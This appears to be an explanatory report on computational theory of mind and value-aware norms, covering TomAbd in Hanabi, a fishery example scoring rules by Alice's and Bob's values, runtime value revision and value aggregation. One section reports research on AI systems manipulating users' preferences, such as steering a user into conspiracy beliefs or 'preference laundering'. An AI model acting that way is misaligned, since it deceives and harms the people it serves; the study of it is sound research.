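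Montes also measured how much the players learned. There are 25 kinds of card, and if a player gives probability p to the card that is really there, the distance from the truth is −log₂₅ p. This is 0 for a player who is certain of the right card and 1 for one who thinks all 25 equally likely. For example, raising the probability of the right card from 1 in 5 to 4 in 5 cuts the distance from 0.5 to about 0.07, a reduction of 86%. Compared with seeing the move alone, the explanations reduced the distance by an average of 85% in teams of two and 91% in teams of five.

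These explanations supplied between 15% and 19% of the information that players gained during a game, but Montes credits them with between 28% and 38% of the final score. Montes estimated how much of the score came from explicit information, using the points scored per unit of information in games without explanations, and credited the explanations with the rest. This assumes that explicit information is worth the same in both kinds of game. The split is approximate, because a team that interprets its hints may also make better use of their literal content.

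The extra reasoning took hundreds of milliseconds per move, and longer in larger teams. A player must track 10 facts about other players' cards in a team of two and 32 in a team of five.

The experiment compares players who interpret hints with players who take them literally, so it does not show that an agent has to reason from Alice's beliefs to interpret her hints well. A programmer could write the meaning of each hint directly into Cathy's program, and Montes reports that other rule-based Hanabi programs reach similar scores. The best program that Montes cites, which combines rules with machine learning, averages 24.6 points. TomAbd's advantage is that its machinery is not specific to Hanabi, though this experiment tested it only on that game.

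Researchers have since tested language models on Hanabi. In *LLM-Hanabi* (2025), the models play in teams of five. A model that gives a hint has to describe how it expects the receiver to interpret it, which is second-order Theory of Mind. A model that receives a hint has to explain why the other player gave it, which is first-order. The models write these interpretations as text, whereas TomAbd produces each explanation from rules that a developer can trace.

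TomAbd's results are encouraging but limited for Alice's purposes as a fisher. They show that a program can replace its beliefs with an estimate of someone else's, learn something useful, and return to its own. But Hanabi players all want the same thing, so nobody has a reason to give a misleading hint. They also follow the same conventions, so the rules Cathy attributes to Alice are the ones Alice uses. Cathy only has to infer the colour and number of some cards. Inferring another player's values from behaviour is harder, and no player in these games did it. The players also didn't judge any norms from another's perspective. Montes added that when combining TomAbd with the earlier work on norms and values.

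### Comparison with a general definition

Cuzzolin argues that researchers have been building partial models of Theory of Mind without first defining what they are trying to build. The proposed definition has two parts:

f(τ): class of agents → model

m(t): environment → insights

The learning process f takes a kind of agent, or one particular agent, and produces a model m of it. The model takes the present situation and produces insights about that agent, such as what it is thinking, what it is feeling or what it will do next. The symbol τ marks the times when experience updates f. Alice's program would apply f to Bob to get a model of him, then apply that model to the state of the fishery to find out how he sees it. Cuzzolin does not restrict what counts as an insight, so an estimate of Bob's value position would qualify.

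TomAbd produces insights of this sort, but it does not learn how to produce them. A programmer writes its rules about what others can see and how they choose, and those rules stay the same however many games the agent plays. Cuzzolin's first principle is that a Theory of Mind should keep improving with experience. TomAbd does not meet this principle, because it updates its beliefs about the game without improving its understanding of the players.

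It does better on some of the other seven principles. It can reason at higher orders, and it combines simulation with general rules about others, although Cuzzolin also wants an agent to form and test hypotheses. It handles uncertainty by keeping several explanations open, but does not rank them by likelihood unless a developer adds probabilities. Montes suggests extending it to explain goals and intentions, which would bring it closer to the range of insights Cuzzolin has in mind.

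The most important principle for Alice may be that an agent should look for new evidence when its observations are ambiguous. Cuzzolin's example is a friend who taps nervously on the table and may be either bored or worried. One can ask the friend which it is. TomAbd only watches what others do. It could hardly do more in Hanabi, where the rules restrict what players may tell each other, but fishers are free to talk.

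Kim, Islam and Goel describe an agent that learns from such conversations in *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). Their agent, SAMI, introduces students on an online master's course to others with similar interests, and has served more than 11,000 users. If a student writes that she works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, SAMI may record Seoul as her present location and match her with the wrong people. When she points this out, SAMI traces the mistake to the step where it read her post, corrects the record, and tells her what it changed. Alice's program could store a correction from Bob as a statement beginning believes(Bob, ...), the form TomAbd already uses, and its next estimate of his view would then include it.

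## Judging a rule by another agent's values: the method and a worked example

TomAbd can help Cathy work out why Alice gave a hint about a card. To judge a fishing rule as Bob would, Alice's program also needs a forecast of what the fishers would do under it, and formulas that score the results by Bob's values. Montes and colleagues took both from their earlier work and combined them with TomAbd's way of swapping one set of beliefs for another. Montes, Osman and Sierra also published the combined method as *Perspective-Dependent Value Alignment of Norms* (2024).

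### Scoring a rule by its outcomes

The method scores a rule by its outcomes, because a rule that sounds fair can still leave one fisher with nothing. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, traces this approach to earlier work with Sierra and others. That work treated norms as changing the future states of the world and judged a norm by how far those states promote a value. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, used the approach to design norms automatically.

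The alignment of a set of norms N with a value v, from a perspective P, is an average over outcomes:

alignment(N, v, P) = Σ p(z) × f(z)

The sum covers every outcome z that could follow from the norms, where p(z) is the probability of z and f(z) is its score under the meaning function for v, as P understands that value. Suppose a rule gives an 80% chance of a peaceful season, which scores 1 for peace, and a 20% chance of a fight, which scores -1. Its alignment with peace is 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6.

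P can be one agent or a chain of agents. For Alice's own score, P is Alice, and for her estimate of Bob's score, P is the chain from Alice to Bob.

An average lets good outcomes cancel bad ones. A rule that is equally likely to lead to peace or to a fight scores 0, the same as a rule with no effect on peace. Montes and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may want to give extra weight to outcomes that strongly oppose a value, but their formula weights outcomes only by probability.

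### Writing rules that a program can analyse

To forecast the effects of a rule, a program needs the rule in a form it can process. Montes, Osman and Sierra (2022), in *A computational model of Ostrom’s Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, created the Action Situation Language to provide that form. They based it on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who sought to identify the components that all social interactions share. Her framework treats the physical surroundings, the characteristics of the people, and the rules as the three outside factors that shape an interaction. Alice and Bob cannot move the fish or quickly become stronger, but they can change the rules.

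The language has four types of rule, which Montes (2021), in *A Computational Model of the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework*, explains using an election:

- Boundary rules determine who may take part, such as people over 18.
- Position rules assign roles, such as voter and candidate.
- Choice rules list the actions open to each role, such as voting for one candidate or for none.
- Control rules determine the effects of those actions, such as that the candidate with the most votes takes office.

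Each rule has a priority number and takes the form "if this condition holds, then this follows, where these further constraints are met". Rules with priority 0 describe how things work, including the laws of nature, before anyone adds a regulation. A new norm gets a higher number and overrides any lower-priority rule that contradicts it. The fishers can therefore try out a norm by adding a few lines, without rewriting the description of the fishery.

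Under the fishery's default rules, both fishers start at the shore and choose one of two spots. If they choose the same one, each decides whether to stay or leave for the other spot. If they make the same decision, they meet again and fight, and the stronger fisher is more likely to win. Montes and colleagues compare these rules with the two that Alice and Bob might agree on. Under the first-in-time rule, fishers who head for the same spot race for it, and the slower one has to leave. Under the first-to-announce rule, one fisher, the announcer, can reserve a spot before anyone sets out.

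The language can enforce a norm by removing the forbidden action or by allowing it and penalizing it with some probability. The fishing rules remove the forbidden action, so a fisher who loses the race cannot refuse to leave. The forecasts for the two alternative rules therefore assume that nobody breaks them.

### Forecasting what the fishers will do

A program called the game engine builds a game tree from the rules. Each path from the root is one possible sequence of moves and chance events. At each stage, the engine looks up what each fisher may do, adds a branch for every combination of moves, and uses the control rules to work out what is true afterwards. It carries over any earlier fact that is compatible with the new ones, so a rule about moving a boat does not have to include the fact that the fishing spots still exist.

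The program then gives each fisher a payoff for each outcome. The better spot is worth 10 and the other 5. Losing a fight subtracts 6, and travelling from one spot to the other subtracts 2. To predict how the fishers will play, the program works backwards from the end of the game to find a subgame perfect equilibrium. This is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own plan, starting from any point in the tree.

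Suppose Alice is the announcer under the first-to-announce rule and has announced the better spot. If Bob goes there too, he will have to leave and will end up with 5 - 2 = 3. If he goes straight to the other spot, he gets 5, so he does that. Alice can foresee this, so she expects 10 from announcing the better spot and keeping her word. The predicted outcome is 10 for Alice and 5 for Bob, with no race or fight.

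Under the first-in-time rule, the program predicts that both fishers will race for the better spot. Bob is faster and wins 62% of the time. Racing is worth 0.62 × 10 + 0.38 × 3 = 7.3 to him, compared with 5 for going straight to the other spot. For Alice, racing is worth 0.38 × 10 + 0.62 × 3 = 5.7, only slightly better than 5. Under the default rules, the program predicts a fight about half the time.

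Forecasts like these can also show that a plausible rule would achieve nothing. Montes and colleagues analysed a game devised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which a monitor may punish a cheat but loses something by doing so. The program predicted that the monitor would let the cheat go. They then added a second monitor who could punish the first for negligence. The cheating continued, because the second monitor did not find it worthwhile to punish anyone either.

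Montes and colleagues report that the time needed to build a tree grows exponentially with the number of agents, control rules and rounds. If ten fishers each have two choices, a single round has 1,024 combinations of moves, and three rounds have more than a billion. Processing several branches at once helps, but the method currently suits small groups and short interactions.

### Switching to Bob's view

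To estimate how well a norm fits one of Bob's values, Alice's program goes through these steps:

1. It adds the norm to the default rules and builds the game tree.
2. It assigns the payoffs, predicts how the fishers will play, and calculates the probability of each outcome by multiplying the probabilities along the path that leads to it.
3. It takes one outcome and adds the facts about it to Alice's belief base, such as where each fisher is and what each has earned.
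4. It saves a copy of the belief base and replaces the contents with its estimate of what Bob would believe.
5. It scores the outcome with the meaning function it now finds there, multiplies the score by the outcome's probability, and adds the result to a running total.
6. It restores Alice's beliefs, removes the facts about that outcome, and repeats steps 3 to 5 for the next one.

When the program has processed every outcome, the running total is the alignment. To calculate Alice's own score, the program uses her beliefs and formulas throughout.

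The belief base also contains the meaning functions, so step 4 replaces Alice's formula for equality with Bob's. But the estimate contains only what the program can derive about Bob. Even if Alice thinks he means the same thing by equality as she does, somebody has to give the program a rule stating that he uses her formula. Without it, the estimate would have no formula for equality, and the program could not score anything by equality.

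The forecast comes before the switch and does not depend on it, so Alice's score for a norm and her estimate of Bob's score are averages over the same outcomes with the same probabilities. The two scores can differ only if Bob believes something different about an outcome or judges it by a different formula.

### How a definition changes a verdict

In the example, Alice scores equality with the formula based on the Gini index, and she believes that Bob uses the one based on the ratio of the lowest income to the highest. His formula gives -1 if anybody earns nothing or makes a loss. For two fishers, the formulas give these scores:

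| Incomes | Gini formula (Alice) | Ratio formula (Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 10 and 3 | 0.46 | -0.40 |
| 10 and 0 | 0 | -1 |

If the fishers earn 10 and 3, Alice concludes that the outcome promotes equality, and Bob concludes that it opposes equality.

The two scales also cover different ranges. With two people and no losses, the Gini index cannot exceed 0.5, so Alice's formula cannot give a score below 0. Even if one fisher takes everything, her program scores the outcome as neutral towards equality. The lowest possible score falls as the group grows, to -0.33 with three people and -0.8 with ten, so a formula that works well for a large group can be a poor choice for two people.

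For two fishers without losses, the formulas always rank definite outcomes in the same order, since both scores rise as the lower income gets closer to the higher one. They can disagree when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one rule always gives the fishers 10 and 3, while another gives them either 10 and 7 or 10 and 0, with equal probability. The Gini formula scores the certain outcome higher (0.46 against 0.41), while the ratio formula scores the gamble higher (-0.30 against -0.40).

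With a third fisher, the two formulas can rank rules differently even when the outcomes are definite. Suppose one rule gives the fishers 0, 10 and 10, and another gives them 1, 1 and 10. The Gini formula scores the first rule higher, at 0.33 against 0, because two of the three fishers get 10. The ratio formula scores it lower, at -1 against -0.8, because one fisher gets nothing. It is hard to say which formula better captures equality. Osman points out that researchers have formalised income inequality in many ways, and argues that a program should learn which definition suits the people concerned.

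### What Alice's program concludes

Alice's program scores the three sets of rules by five values. Besides equality, these are:

- **Achievement.** Alice divides her payoff by 10, the value of the better spot. She believes that Bob measures his success against hers, using the formula (2/π) × arctan(his payoff - her payoff). This gives 0 if they earn the same, 0.5 if he is 1 ahead, and 0.87 if he is 5 ahead, with the same scores in the negative if he is behind.
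- **Power.** Winning a fight or a race scores 1, and losing one scores -1.
- **Benevolence.** An outcome scores 1 if there was no fight or race, and -1 if there was.
- **Conformity.** An announcer scores 1 for going to the announced spot and -1 for going elsewhere. Anyone who is not the announcer scores 0.

Alice assumes that Bob defines the last three as she does, but for himself. She also assumes that he shares her factual beliefs, except that he overlooks her travel costs when they end up at different spots.

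Montes and colleagues report the following scores, where "Bob" means Alice's estimate of Bob's score:

| Value | Perspective | Default | First-in-time | First-to-announce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Alice | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| | Bob | -0.51 | -0.15 | 0.00 |
| Achievement | Alice | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| | Bob | 0.09 | 0.19 | -0.87 |
| Power | Alice | 0.13 | -0.24 | 0.00 |
| | Bob | -0.13 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
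| Benevolence | Alice | -0.02 | -1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Bob | -0.02 | -1.00 | 1.00 |
| Conformity | Alice | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | Bob | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | Alice | 1.09 | 0.09 | 3.84 |
| | Bob | -0.57 | -0.73 | 0.13 |

A false belief raises Bob's equality score under the first-in-time rule. In 62% of cases he wins the race and earns 10, while Alice travels to the other spot and earns 3. He thinks she earns 5, so his formula gives 0. In the other 38%, she earns 10 and he earns 3, which scores -0.4. The average is 0.38 × -0.4 = -0.15. If Bob knew about Alice's travel costs, he would score both outcomes at -0.4, so the average would also be -0.4. The rule would then look worse to him, though his values and definitions would be the same.

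Alice's equality scores don't follow directly from the payoffs. Under the first-to-announce rule the fishers earn 10 and 5, for which the Gini formula gives 0.67, but the table has 0.84. Adding 8 to every payoff first reproduces the published figures. The lowest possible payoff is -8, for a fisher who travels to the other spot and loses a fight there, so this adjustment removes negative incomes, which the Gini index does not handle well. It also makes incomes look more equal, since 18 and 13 are proportionally closer than 10 and 5. Some of the gap between Alice's 0.84 and Bob's 0 is therefore due to the adjustment and not to their definitions. Alice would choose the same rule without the adjustment, because the first-to-announce rule would still total 3.67 for her, while the default rules could total at most 1.59 even with a perfect equality score.

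For Alice, the first-to-announce rule is best by every value except power. She would have to give power about 22 times the weight of her other values before she preferred the default rules. Any change of rules makes Bob better off by at least one value and worse off by at least one other, so the program adds up his scores. The first-to-announce rule has the highest total for him too, and Alice therefore proposes it.

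She can't use the totals to work out who gains more from the rule, because hers and Bob's come from different formulas with different ranges. For her proposal, she only needs to compare Bob's total for this rule with his totals for the other rules.

### How the conclusion depends on Bob's weights

Adding up the scores treats all five values as equally important to Bob. Montes and colleagues present this as a simplification for the example and leave how to combine values to future work. But it has a large effect on the result, because the first-to-announce rule does very well on benevolence (1) and very badly on achievement (-0.87). Bob's achievement score is low because he ends up 5 behind Alice.

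Suppose that achievement matters twice as much to Bob as each of the other values. His totals then become:

| Weight on achievement | Default | First-in-time | First-to-announce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.57 | -0.73 | 0.13 |
| 2 | -0.48 | -0.54 | -0.74 |

The rule Alice proposes goes from Bob's favourite to his least favourite. If they can't agree, the default rules stay in force, so Bob should refuse her offer if it scores lower than the defaults. It does so once he gives achievement more than about 1.73 times the weight of the other values. That ratio is not extreme, since a fisher might easily rate achievement at 7 and the others at 4 in Schwartz's survey.

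The result also depends on how much weight Bob gives benevolence. If he gives it half the weight of the other values, his totals are -0.56 for the default rules, -0.23 for first-in-time and -0.37 for first-to-announce. He would still accept Alice's proposal over the default rules, but he would prefer the first-in-time rule and might make a counter-offer.

Bob's definition of benevolence matters as much as the weight he gives it. The formula in the example treats a race as being as bad as a fight, so the first-in-time rule, which eliminates violence, scores -1 on benevolence, while the default rules, under which the fishers fight about half the time, score -0.02. If Bob objected to fights but not to races, his total for first-in-time would rise from -0.73 to 1.27, well above the 0.13 for Alice's proposal. If Alice then assumed that he shared her definition, she would offer him the wrong rule,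 even if she had his weights right.

Bob's achievement score is low because Alice is always the announcer, so she always gets the better spot. In the 2022 version of the game, the program chose the announcer at random, but Montes and colleagues gave Alice the role permanently for the comparison of values. If a fair coin toss chose the announcer, Bob would be 5 ahead half the time and 5 behind the other half, so his achievement score would average 0. He would also score 0.5 for conformity, since he would sometimes have an announcement to honour. His total would rise from 0.13 to 1.5, and he would prefer one of the alternatives only if he gave achievement more than 12 times the weight of his other values.

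The coin toss would lower Alice's total from 3.84 to 3.09, which is still far above her total for either of the other sets of rules. It would therefore be a sensible concession if she is unsure of Bob's weights. Her program could have produced this result by the same method, but it can only compare the rules it is given. Montes and colleagues have not connected their norm language to a program that searches for better rules.

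### Weaknesses in the forecast

The scores depend on a forecast of what the fishers will do, and the forecast for the default rules appears to be wrong. In it, when the two meet at the better spot, Bob always stays and Alice stays 82% of the time. The published probabilities imply that she wins about 63% of their fights. If Bob is certain to stay, then staying is worth 0.63 × 10 - 0.37 × 6 = 4.1 to her and leaving is worth 3, so she should always stay. Bob would then get 3 by leaving, but slightly less than 0 on average by fighting, so he should always leave. Both can work this out before leaving the shore, so Alice should go straight to the better spot and Bob straight to the other one.

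In an exact equilibrium, then, the fishers never fight under the default rules. Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 5, just as they do when she announces. Bob's total for the default rules would be 0.13, the same as for Alice's proposal. Alice's total would be 2.84, and her proposal would score higher only because it gives her a point for keeping her word. She would still prefer the first-to-announce rule, but Bob would have no reason to agree to it. Real fishers might still fight, but the example's assumptions do not support that prediction, and much of the apparent benefit of a new rule depends on it.

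Another difficulty is that the program judges outcomes by the fishers' values but predicts their behavior only from their payoffs. It predicts that Bob will race for the better spot because racing is worth 7.3 to him and the other spot only 5. It then gives the first-in-time rule the lowest possible score for benevolence because there was a race. But if Bob dislikes races as much as that score suggests, he might go straight to the other spot and accept the lower payoff. There would then be no race, and the rule would score 1 for benevolence.

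When Alice's program takes Bob's perspective, it switches to his definitions and his beliefs about the outcome but keeps her assumptions about payoffs and about how people choose their moves. Montes and colleagues chose this design deliberately, and they say the program could easily be changed to switch these assumptions too. It would then need information about what each outcome is worth to Bob and how he expects others to behave, which is much more than a few formulas.

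All of the information about Bob in Alice's program comes from rules that Montes and colleagues wrote by hand. These rules describe his beliefs and definitions, including his ignorance of her travel costs and his habit of comparing his earnings with hers. The table therefore shows what follows if Bob is as they describe him, but it provides no evidence that the program could describe a real Bob correctly.

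They also did not run a negotiation. No second program played Bob with values that might differ from Alice's estimate. Nobody tested whether he would accept her proposal, or whether she would reach an agreement sooner than a program that knew nothing about him. Osman judged in 2025 that the method "could eventually help agents" when they negotiate over norms.

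## The case for revising values during operation or settling them by agreement

A temporary switch leaves Alice's program with the values she gave it, even if her priorities have since changed. Some researchers therefore want agents to update their values while running. Others want a group to agree on one set of values for all its members' programs, so that no program has to guess what another person cares about.

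### Values that keep up with people

In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue that systems should reason about values over long periods. For example, a system may need to put sustainability ahead of other values as concern about the environment grows. But they also expect people to make short-term compromises. Someone who normally cycles to work may drive in a storm and make up for it by giving up a weekend trip by car. A program that lowered the weight of sustainability after the drive would be treating a single exception as a change of values. Tzeng and Dignum acknowledge that it is unclear when a temporary deviation has become permanent. Their paper lists the obstacles to this approach but does not include a program.

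*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) would let a system revise people's ethical preferences only within fixed limits. It adopts the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, which covers what law, regulation and safety require, and soft ethics, which covers the choices that remain. In the paper's example of a drone that monitors the environment, hard ethics includes aviation rules. Soft ethics includes how much data the drone should collect near houses and how far it may disturb wildlife, and the answers may vary with the place and the season.

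The drone's designers would leave these soft questions to be settled during operation. They would specify how the drone finds out what people want, represents and updates their preferences, and detects conflicts. The drone would then look for a trade-off that operators, residents and conservation agencies could accept, check it against the hard limits, and record the preferences and circumstances behind it. If residents objected to being filmed, the drone might fly over their gardens less often, but no request could lead it to break an aviation rule. Autili and colleagues call this a research agenda and say they offer no concrete solution. One of their open questions is how a system can learn from feedback without letting people manipulate it.

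Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, express a similar division of labour as a formula:

a\*(s) = the action a with the highest v(s, a), among the actions acceptable in s

Here s is the situation and v(s, a) is how well action a satisfies the agent's values. Revising the values changes v, but the norms still determine which actions are acceptable. These limits contain the damage from a bad revision only if they are good ones. Sileno and Zurek point out that hard limits may exclude valuable conduct, or may be incomplete, misinterpreted or out of date, so somebody has to keep reviewing them. Their architecture is also a conceptual sketch.

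In the fishery, the rules can change as well as the values. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) uses the term value-norm equilibrium for a state in which a community's norms fit its members' values. No equilibrium is permanent, because members come and go and both norms and values change. When the norms no longer fit the values, the community can revise a norm, or the members can reconsider their values.

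Suppose Bob's program finds, season after season, that obeying the first-to-announce rule makes him lose what he cares about. Ajmeri and colleagues propose that an agent should monitor such conflicts and start a review when they pass a threshold. The program would re-examine the order and strength of Bob's values, ask him where necessary, and use the result in its later decisions, in a way that others can audit. The community would use measures of misalignment to find norms that need changing. People stop trusting the norms if norms and values lag behind events, and they can no longer coordinate if norms and values change too quickly. Ajmeri and colleagues set out six research challenges and have not built the system.

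### Who decides, and by what standard

All of these proposals need someone with the authority to approve a revision. For Alice's program, the obvious person is Alice. If the program has to ask her before changing her weights, it can keep up with changes in her values without becoming less loyal to her.

But even one person may give conflicting instructions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user with health problems who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She has consented to both policies, so the assistant has to decide which consent to honor.

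The drone serves many people, some of whom never chose to deal with it. Tzeng and Dignum list six groups whose values might matter: direct users, those who deploy a system, those it affects, the majority of society, vulnerable groups, and policymakers. Autili and colleagues would have such parties negotiate, but they add that choosing who takes part, who represents whom, and what information they receive is itself an ethical matter. Consent is therefore a much better safeguard for a personal negotiator than for a drone over a town.

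It is also hard to say what makes a revision an improvement. Suppose Alice's program weights her catch at 0.7 and peace at 0.3. One rule scores 0.8 for catch and 0 for peace, and another scores 0.2 and 0.8. The first rule wins by 0.56 to 0.38. If the program swaps the two weights, the second wins by 0.62 to 0.24. Each set of weights favours a different rule, so the scores cannot show which weights Alice should have.

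*Modelling Value Change* (de Wildt and van de Poel, 2024) uses a pragmatist account of values, which offers a standard outside both sets of weights. On this account, values are tools for recognising and resolving moral problems, and they may change when they no longer serve that purpose. Sustainability, for instance, emerged as a value in the 1980s in response to environmental problems that existing values could not resolve. By this standard, the fishers have a reason to revise their values if the present ones lead to a fight every season.

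De Wildt and van de Poel built a simulation of whole societies, not an agent that revises its own values. The simulated societies adopt technologies to meet their needs, the technologies cause moral problems, and values change in response. The simulation reproduced long periods of stability, sudden moral revolutions, and lock-in, where a society keeps using a technology that is morally unacceptable. De Wildt and van de Poel note that these results do not show whether real societies work this way.

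The pragmatist standard isn't neutral either. De Wildt and van de Poel assume that people need to hold the relevant value to recognise a problem, so a society without environmental values may ignore pollution until it becomes undeniable. Fishers who don't care about equality would see no problem if Bob always got the worse spot. Still, the standard gives Alice something to consider besides the scores, such as whether the fights have stopped.

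A good fit between norms and values is a weaker test, because a community could pass it by teaching its members to like a bad rule. Ajmeri and colleagues accept that disobedience can be desirable, but they propose "influencing the values" of members as well as refining the norms.

### Changing people to suit the system

A program that tries to satisfy a person can do what she wants, or it can change what she wants into something easier to provide. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem. Standard models of an AI system's choices contain the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each state, and a fixed reward function that scores the results. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which determines how she scores everything. The system's actions can alter it:

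T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a, taken in state s with a person in cognitive state θ, leads to the new state s′ and the new cognitive state θ′.

In one of their examples, a system can show a user conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores -100 because he does not want it, but it turns him into a believer, and each further exposure then scores +100. The running total is -100 after one exposure, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that adds up the user's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. By the end he really is satisfied, although he would originally have wanted the system never to show him conspiracy theories.

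Judging everything by the user's original preferences would prevent this conversion but cause what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If he were already a believer when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and would try to convert him again if he changed his mind. Original preferences can also give a system a reason to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate a poet's life. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

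A system that plans only one step ahead would leave the first user alone, because the benefit comes too late. But it might still show people clickbait, which attracts them at once and only later makes them trust the system less.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including satisfying the person's final preferences, satisfying the preferences she would have had without the system, and satisfying one set of preferences that the designer considers correct. Every objective either allows undesirable influence or can make the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective permits a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing when judged from every cognitive state the person could reach. In the conspiracy example, doing nothing is the only policy that meets this standard. A ban on all influence would also defeat the purpose of a tutor or a therapy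 chatbot, which people use because they want to change.

Companies may also have reasons to shift what people want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves users towards commercially or politically valuable preferences and then appears to serve their wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness, from rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments that the person can endorse, but acknowledges that harmful manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate influence. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes in people's values or block legitimate ones.

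Asking for consent does not fully solve the problem, because the wording of the question can affect the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites experiments in which people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the figures were equivalent. If Alice's program asks how much inequality she would tolerate for the sake of peace, she may give equality less weight than if it asks how much conflict she would risk for a fair share. Answers to open questions can be hard to interpret. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) reports that people asked to state their values in free text often give political slogans, which may express loyalty to a group or stand for a more complicated view.

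Fixed limits, consent and logs are still useful here. A limit could forbid Alice's program to hide information from her to change her mind. A log could record her earlier weights, the question the program asked, and what it had shown her before asking, so that she or an auditor could look for signs of steering. But people would still have to judge which influences were legitimate.

### Averaging a group's values

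If Alice and Bob agreed on one set of values, their programs could evaluate every rule by it without estimating each other's views. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, built a method for finding such a set. Each member of a group states how strongly each value favours doing or not doing each action, on a scale from -1 to +1, and how much they prefer one value to another. According to *Finding our common moral values* (2025), this was still the only published way of aggregating value systems. A later version, in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, also estimates each member's value system.

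For each number that the members have to agree on, the program looks for the consensus x with the smallest overall distance from what they want:

distance = (Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − x|^p)^(1/p)

The sum covers the members, xᵢ is member i's number, and wᵢ is that member's influence. The designer chooses p. Setting it to 1 minimises the total distance, which Lera-Leri and colleagues describe as utilitarian. Setting it to infinity minimises the distance of whoever is furthest away, which they describe as egalitarian. When p is 2, the consensus is the weighted average.

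Suppose a third fisher, Dan, joins Alice and Bob, and the three care only about equality and achievement. Alice gives equality a weight of 0.8, Bob 0.75 and Dan 0.1, and each gives the rest to achievement. With equal influence, the results are:

| Setting | Shared weight on equality | Distance from Alice | Distance from Bob | Distance from Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (median) | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.65 |
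| p = 2 (average) | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| p = ∞ (midpoint of the extremes) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The average leaves Dan worst off, and its effect on the choice of rule can be larger than these distances suggest. Suppose all three people score pooling the catch at 0.8 for equality and 0 for achievement, and the first-in-time rule at 0 for equality and 0.8 for achievement. Under the average weights, pooling wins by 0.44 to 0.36. Under Dan's own weights, pooling scores 0.08 and first-in-time scores 0.72, so he must follow a rule he strongly opposes.

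Setting p to infinity would give Dan the first-in-time rule, but two of the three fishers would then get the rule they like less. The group would also choose first-in-time if Dan counted twice because he fished for two households, since the average would then fall to about 0.44. The members therefore have to agree on p and on how much influence each of them has before the program can compute their consensus.

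Lera-Leri and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they applied the method to 34 countries in the European Values Study. They set each country's weight on religiosity to the share of its citizens who consider religion important, and gave the rest to permissiveness. With p at 1 and equal influence for each country, the consensus weight on religiosity was 0.504. Weighting the countries by population reduced it to 0.444, which put permissiveness ahead. With p at infinity, it was 0.580 with or without population weighting, the midpoint between Georgia's 0.94 and Czechia's 0.22. The weights of the other 32 countries could have been quite different without changing that result, as long as they stayed between those two. They present the study as an illustration of the method, not as a finding about European values.

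### Several agreements instead of one

Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, let people form several groups, each with its own shared values. Members state their weights, their judgements of each option, and how far they would be willing to move on each. The program then works as follows:

1. It links two members if the differences between them are smaller than both members' limits.
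2. It moves each member's current position a little towards those of the linked members, and a little back towards what that member originally wanted.
3. It corrects any numbers that have moved outside the permitted range.
4. It removes links between members who are now too far apart and adds links between those who have come close enough.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until each linked group settles on common values.

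Members exchange values only with those they can link to, so no central computer has to collect everyone's values. In the experiments, however, every member could reach every other.

The method also assumes that people mind a change more if it affects a value they care about. Moving a judgement from xᵢ to x costs member i this much:

cost = ((x − xᵢ) / (1 − weight of the value))²

In one example, two friends both rate the safety of a private car at 3 out of 7, but one gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.3. The cost of raising the shared rating to 4 is 6.25 for the first friend and about 2 for the second.

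A similar formula applies to the weights themselves, and it gives people with lopsided weights a lot of influence. If Alice, Bob and Dan were willing to join one group, the group would give equality a weight of about 0.31, compared with the plain average of 0.55. Dan's weight of 0.9 on achievement gives him more than twice the influence of the other two combined. Alice would then be the worst off. With stricter limits, Alice and Bob would settle on about 0.78 and Dan would keep his own values. That represents all three much better, but they share the same water and still need a common rule, so Alice and Bob would have to bargain with Dan. Their programs would again need some idea of what he would accept.

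The limits are supposed to ensure that no member has to accept too large a change. But the published algorithm checks the gap between linked members, not how far each has moved from their starting point. Suppose four members weight equality at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and each will accept a difference of up to 0.25. Each can link to the next, so all four can end up at 0.5. The two at the ends will then have moved by 0.3, which is more than they agreed to.

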